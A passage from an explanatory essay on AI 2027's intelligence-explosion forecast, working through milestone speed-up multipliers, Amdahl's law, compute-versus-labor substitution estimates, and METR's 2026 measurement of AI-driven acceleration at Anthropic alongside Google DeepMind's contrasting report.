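Next they estimated how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the missing skills, since people are bad at guessing which abilities will be hardest to automate. Otherwise their median was 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. They estimated about 2 years if the AI only needed new training exercises, and about 5 if the training also required much more computing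 power or if the gap was a scientific problem. They thought a scientific problem would take years to solve but not decades, judging by the barriers that game-playing AI had overcome in the previous decade.

The AI R&D progress multiplier is 5 at the start of this step and 25 at the end, because an AI that does the whole job helps more than one that only codes. If x is the share of the four years' work already done, and the multiplier rises smoothly as 5 × 5ˣ, the total time is

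4 × ∫₀¹ dx / (5 × 5ˣ) = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, mainly because it includes a 15% chance of no gap. FutureSearch's forecasters gave 0.55 years.

The calculated time to a superhuman AI researcher depends surprisingly little on how much the superhuman coder speeds up research. The table shows this time for three starting values of the research speed multiplier, first if the multiplier stays constant until that researcher arrives and then if it rises smoothly to 25.

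| Starting multiplier | Stays constant | Rises smoothly to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 (no speed-up) | 4 years | 1.2 years |

Even if a superhuman coder didn't speed up research at all, a superhuman AI researcher would follow within 15 months, provided that each step towards it sped up the remaining steps. So showing that a speedup of 5 is too high isn't enough to refute the forecast. It depends at least as much on the four-year estimate, since every time in the table is proportional to it, and on AIs becoming useful at research well before they can do all of it.

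### The rest of the explosion

Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the later steps the same way. The human-only column gives the time people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next (80% range) | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
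| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

At the median estimates, work that would take human researchers 118 years is finished in 13 months. This is the calculation behind Alexander's remark about 2070 and 2100. The date ranges are very wide, even though the simulation treats the multipliers as known. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress.

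The multiplier of 25 rests mostly on small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered an AI company where everyone worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, and so had a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Six AI safety researchers had answered a similar question on Slack, and their median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who rely more on computing, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. At 30 times the speed, that gives about 7 times the progress. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8 times.) They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gives 26.

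A survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies led to a similar figure, 24. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That factor is based on answers from eight of the forecasters' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one.

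Lifland derived the 19 years from an assumption about diminishing returns. In his central case, it takes 10 years of research effort at the 2025 rate to automate the median researcher at a leading company, and 5 more to match the best one. That step multiplies the total effort by 1.5. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such steps further on, so reaching it takes two more multiplications:

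15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years.

If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60.

The explosion can continue past the human level only if research taste can also improve past it. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best person. In their surveys, the best researchers were far ahead of the median, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and it would be a strange coincidence if the ceiling lay just above the best human alive. This is a reasonable argument for some room above human ability, but it gives little indication of how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and guesses how deep it is miles from shore.

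### Taste against harder ideas

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that simulates coding, research taste and computing power separately, instead of relying on a guess about how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next. Most of the new model's very fast takeoffs come from improvements in research taste.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP interview released in August 2026, some months after it was recorded, Lifland told Daniel Filan that unlimited coding labor would make research only about 15 times as fast in the model. The company could then write any program instantly, but it would still have a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and be no better at choosing them. Better taste in choosing experiments multiplies the value of that computing power, so a company with 5 times the taste gets 5 times as much from each experiment.

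Taste has to race against the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. The model describes the race with two quantities:

- β is how many times accumulated research must grow tenfold to make software ten times as efficient. It is higher when ideas are harder to find.
- M measures how quickly taste improves. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies taste by 10ᴹ.

If M is greater than β, each round of improvement pays for a faster one. With coding and computing power held fixed, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the one before is

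b = 2^(β/M − 1).

With Lifland's median parameters, β/M is about 1.27 and b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and taste alone does not produce an explosion. The equivalent ratio in the AI 2027 model was about 0.7, which requires taste to improve about twice as fast as ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes four months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings would take 11 months, and infinitely many would take just over 13. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, five would take 30 months.

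The simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings get faster in 38% of them, and 17% are at least as explosive as AI 2027. Takeoff can also be quick without this effect, because companies keep adding chips and coding continues to improve. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and the option of switching to research that needs less computing power. He told Filan that his median was two years and his 80th percentile about ten. A year-long explosion had been his and Kokotajlo's central estimate, but Lifland now considered it less likely than not.

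The value of M is poorly known. To estimate it, the forecasters asked people at AI companies how much researchers differ in taste, then looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range at other skills. Lifland said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AIs' research taste improves as they become more capable. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the parameter values. A company must also train a model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues accounted for this in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

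In the model, takeoff also tends to be faster if automated coding arrives earlier. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% are more explosive than AI 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. If coding turns out to need relatively little computing power and few new ideas, the same is probably true of research taste. Kokotajlo is less sure of the link, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips, which could make it very fast.

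Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have since come to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written in November, they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic, which they worked out as a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, so the model had probably underestimated how much AI helps before it fully automates coding. This makes a short gap between coder and researcher more plausible, but it does not directly measure whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

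## The case that other bottlenecks would hold progress back, and what 2026 measurements show

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a job. If coding takes up a share p of research time and becomes s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If researchers spend half their time coding and coding becomes 100 times as fast, their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.98. Even infinitely fast coding would only raise that to 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. For a factor of 5 with coding 100 times as fast, coding would have to take up about 81% of their time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate depends partly on the gains they expected from reorganizing research around code that is quick to produce.

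### Newman's requirements

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, doubted that coding makes up anywhere near 80% of an engineer's job. In *When Decades Become Days*, he reported that engineers spend a lot of their time on other work. He argued that even an AI that took over 80% of an engineer's work would fall well short of a fivefold speed-up, because progress also depends on chips and data.

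Newman counted four requirements for the scenario's timetable. People have to build the first really useful AI researchers largely without AI's help. Those AIs must then speed up their own development, by a factor he put at 2,500 by the end of the scenario. One way would be to choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half the experiments, and use one twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. AI's abilities must also become more even across tasks. For example, models have long beaten the average radiologist at many image tasks without being ready to do a radiologist's job. Lifland expects the judgment that AIs learn on large coding projects to carry over to other work, though this is still a hypothesis.

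The fourth requirement is that all of this happens inside the lab, but some problems appear only outside it. Waymo discovered that its driverless cars honked at each other in the middle of the night only after it rented a San Francisco parking lot for them. Kokotajlo told Patel that the world relevant to AI research is inside the data center, but this doesn't cover superhuman skill in business or biology. Newman added that basically everything else has to go right too.

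When Newman first raised these ideas on LessWrong, commenters pointed to how AI 2027 defines its milestones. Under Amdahl's law, an AI that is superb at 99% of research but no help with the last 1% could speed up research at most 100 times. But it wouldn't count as a superhuman AI researcher, which must do the best human's whole job 30 times as fast, including the parts it is weakest at. The objection is then about timing, since people may need much longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's four years to remove the last weaknesses.

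The reply is much weaker for a superhuman coder. By definition, no coding task holds the AI back, but the definition doesn't cover choosing and interpreting experiments. That work would continue at its old speed and, by Amdahl's law, limit the overall speedup.

The law's one real weakness is that p need not stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each improvement in AI as shrinking the share of research that only people can do, so the ceiling on the speed-up keeps rising. But by design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

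### Whether labor can replace chips

An AI company with unlimited brilliant researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for scarce chips. They combined research computing power K and labor L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

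Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Amdahl's formula is the special case σ = 0.5, with computing power in the place of the work that doesn't speed up. With equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, 100 times the labor would have these effects:

| σ | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 |
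| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

When σ is below 1, adding labor can raise effort only up to a limit. A software intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of computing power to staff between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price of the two changed. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got 2.58. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

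The two estimates come from the same history. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could substitute for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as they became more expensive, so they probably could not do without them.

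The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also fragile, because calculating computing prices differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. In practice, the disagreement is over whether results from small experiments hold for the largest models. If they do, better researchers can use fewer chips.

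*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data, computing power for the final training runs, and computing power for running the AI researchers as possible shortages, in addition to experiments.

### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its code output in the second quarter of 2026 was 8 times its earlier level, which allows a rough check on Amdahl's law. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and each piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most have doubled. Thomas Kwa of METR sees two possible explanations for the larger increase. Either coding became at least 23 times as fast and other work now holds researchers back, or coding sped up less but the extra code is very valuable. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

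Code output is a very indirect measure of AI progress, which METR set out to assess more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

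Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and does not show how much faster AI is improving at messier work.

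METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions include the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

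METR's access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private account.

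A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, worked backwards from METR's result to estimate that boost. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and she used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumed that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, which makes the required labor boost the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised the estimate to about 10, which would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day.

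Anthropic's staff had reported 12x in informal Slack polls. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the squaring step assumes σ = 1, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine σ.

### Google DeepMind's different result

In October, Google DeepMind published a safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), with the first of its Gemini 4 models. According to Decrypt's summary, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

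On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems were helping researchers design, train and debug newer AI systems. He did not claim that the process runs without people (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

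The October and November statements can both be true. Three more Gemini 4 models had come out since the October report, and if ideas are getting harder to find, AI can contribute a great deal to progress that only stays on trend. But the October finding came from a tracked index and the November one from an interview, so the October finding deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes new figures. The October finding also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without measurably faster progress.

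### What the AI Futures Project inferred

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their factor of 1.7 is close to 1.72, which is 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. Using the figure for all developers, 1.4, instead of 1.9 would give only 1.3.

The factor of 1.7 covers all AI progress, while AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. By Cotra's conversion, 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 2 to 2.4, well below the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder.

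The forecasters then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
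| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable, because the filter keeps only simulations that were extreme under the August model. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If the simulations must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date is later.

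Several of the other methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The self-reports behind the last method may be exaggerated, which would make its date too early. Most of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement among the methods is weaker support than six separate lines of evidence would be. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned of possible modeling errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

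They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown.

### Replies to the November update

Davidson, whose model appears in the table, was less convinced. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separated the evidence for an early date from the evidence for an explosion, and thought the case for an early date had become much stronger. An explosion requires better AI to supply more research labor, that labor to produce more research despite limited chips, and that research to produce better AI.

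METR's findings made him much more confident in the first link but only slightly more confident in the second. Progress had doubled without faster growth in the computing power used for training, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps. But the doubling doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

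Even this limited conclusion depends on whether computing power for experiments stayed near its trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks it almost certainly did not, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but had not ruled out faster growth in computing power for experiments. According to a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

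Tadepalli also found the reported labor uplift implausible. He calculated that even with a 7x uplift, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a labor uplift of about 1.3x and an overall acceleration of 1.10x to 1.12x.

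That survey probably understates AI's full effect, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher. Still, 1.24 times 1.11 is about 1.4, METR's figure for all developers. Chips could account for most of an acceleration that size, but an acceleration of 1.9 would be much harder to explain without a large contribution from AI.

He also objects that Google DeepMind seemed to catch up with its rivals without Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that AI help is not yet decisive. He adds that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its findings are little evidence of how quickly an automated researcher would master fields where data is scarce.

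### A threshold or a gradual build-up

If METR is even roughly right, AI began to speed up research well before the full automation of coding. The AI Futures forecasters' August median dates for that step were all late 2027 or later. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The finding counts against the view that the feedback loop starts only when the superhuman coder arrives. It counts less against AI 2027's forecast, because the simulations behind the scenario already had the speed-up growing gradually before then. The speed-up appears to have started earlier than the forecast's authors expected. If both of the AI Futures Project's estimates are right, the gain from AI rose from 20% in May to 70% in November. At that rate it doubles every 3.3 months, but both estimates are uncertain.

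Gradual automation can still lead to a sudden acceleration. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2 when AI does half of all research, 5 at 80%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent. But those percentages refer to the whole of research. If a company finishes automating its coding while people still choose the experiments, coding's share of the work limits the speed-up. If chips are the limit, the speed-up levels off before it reaches the large gains near full automation.
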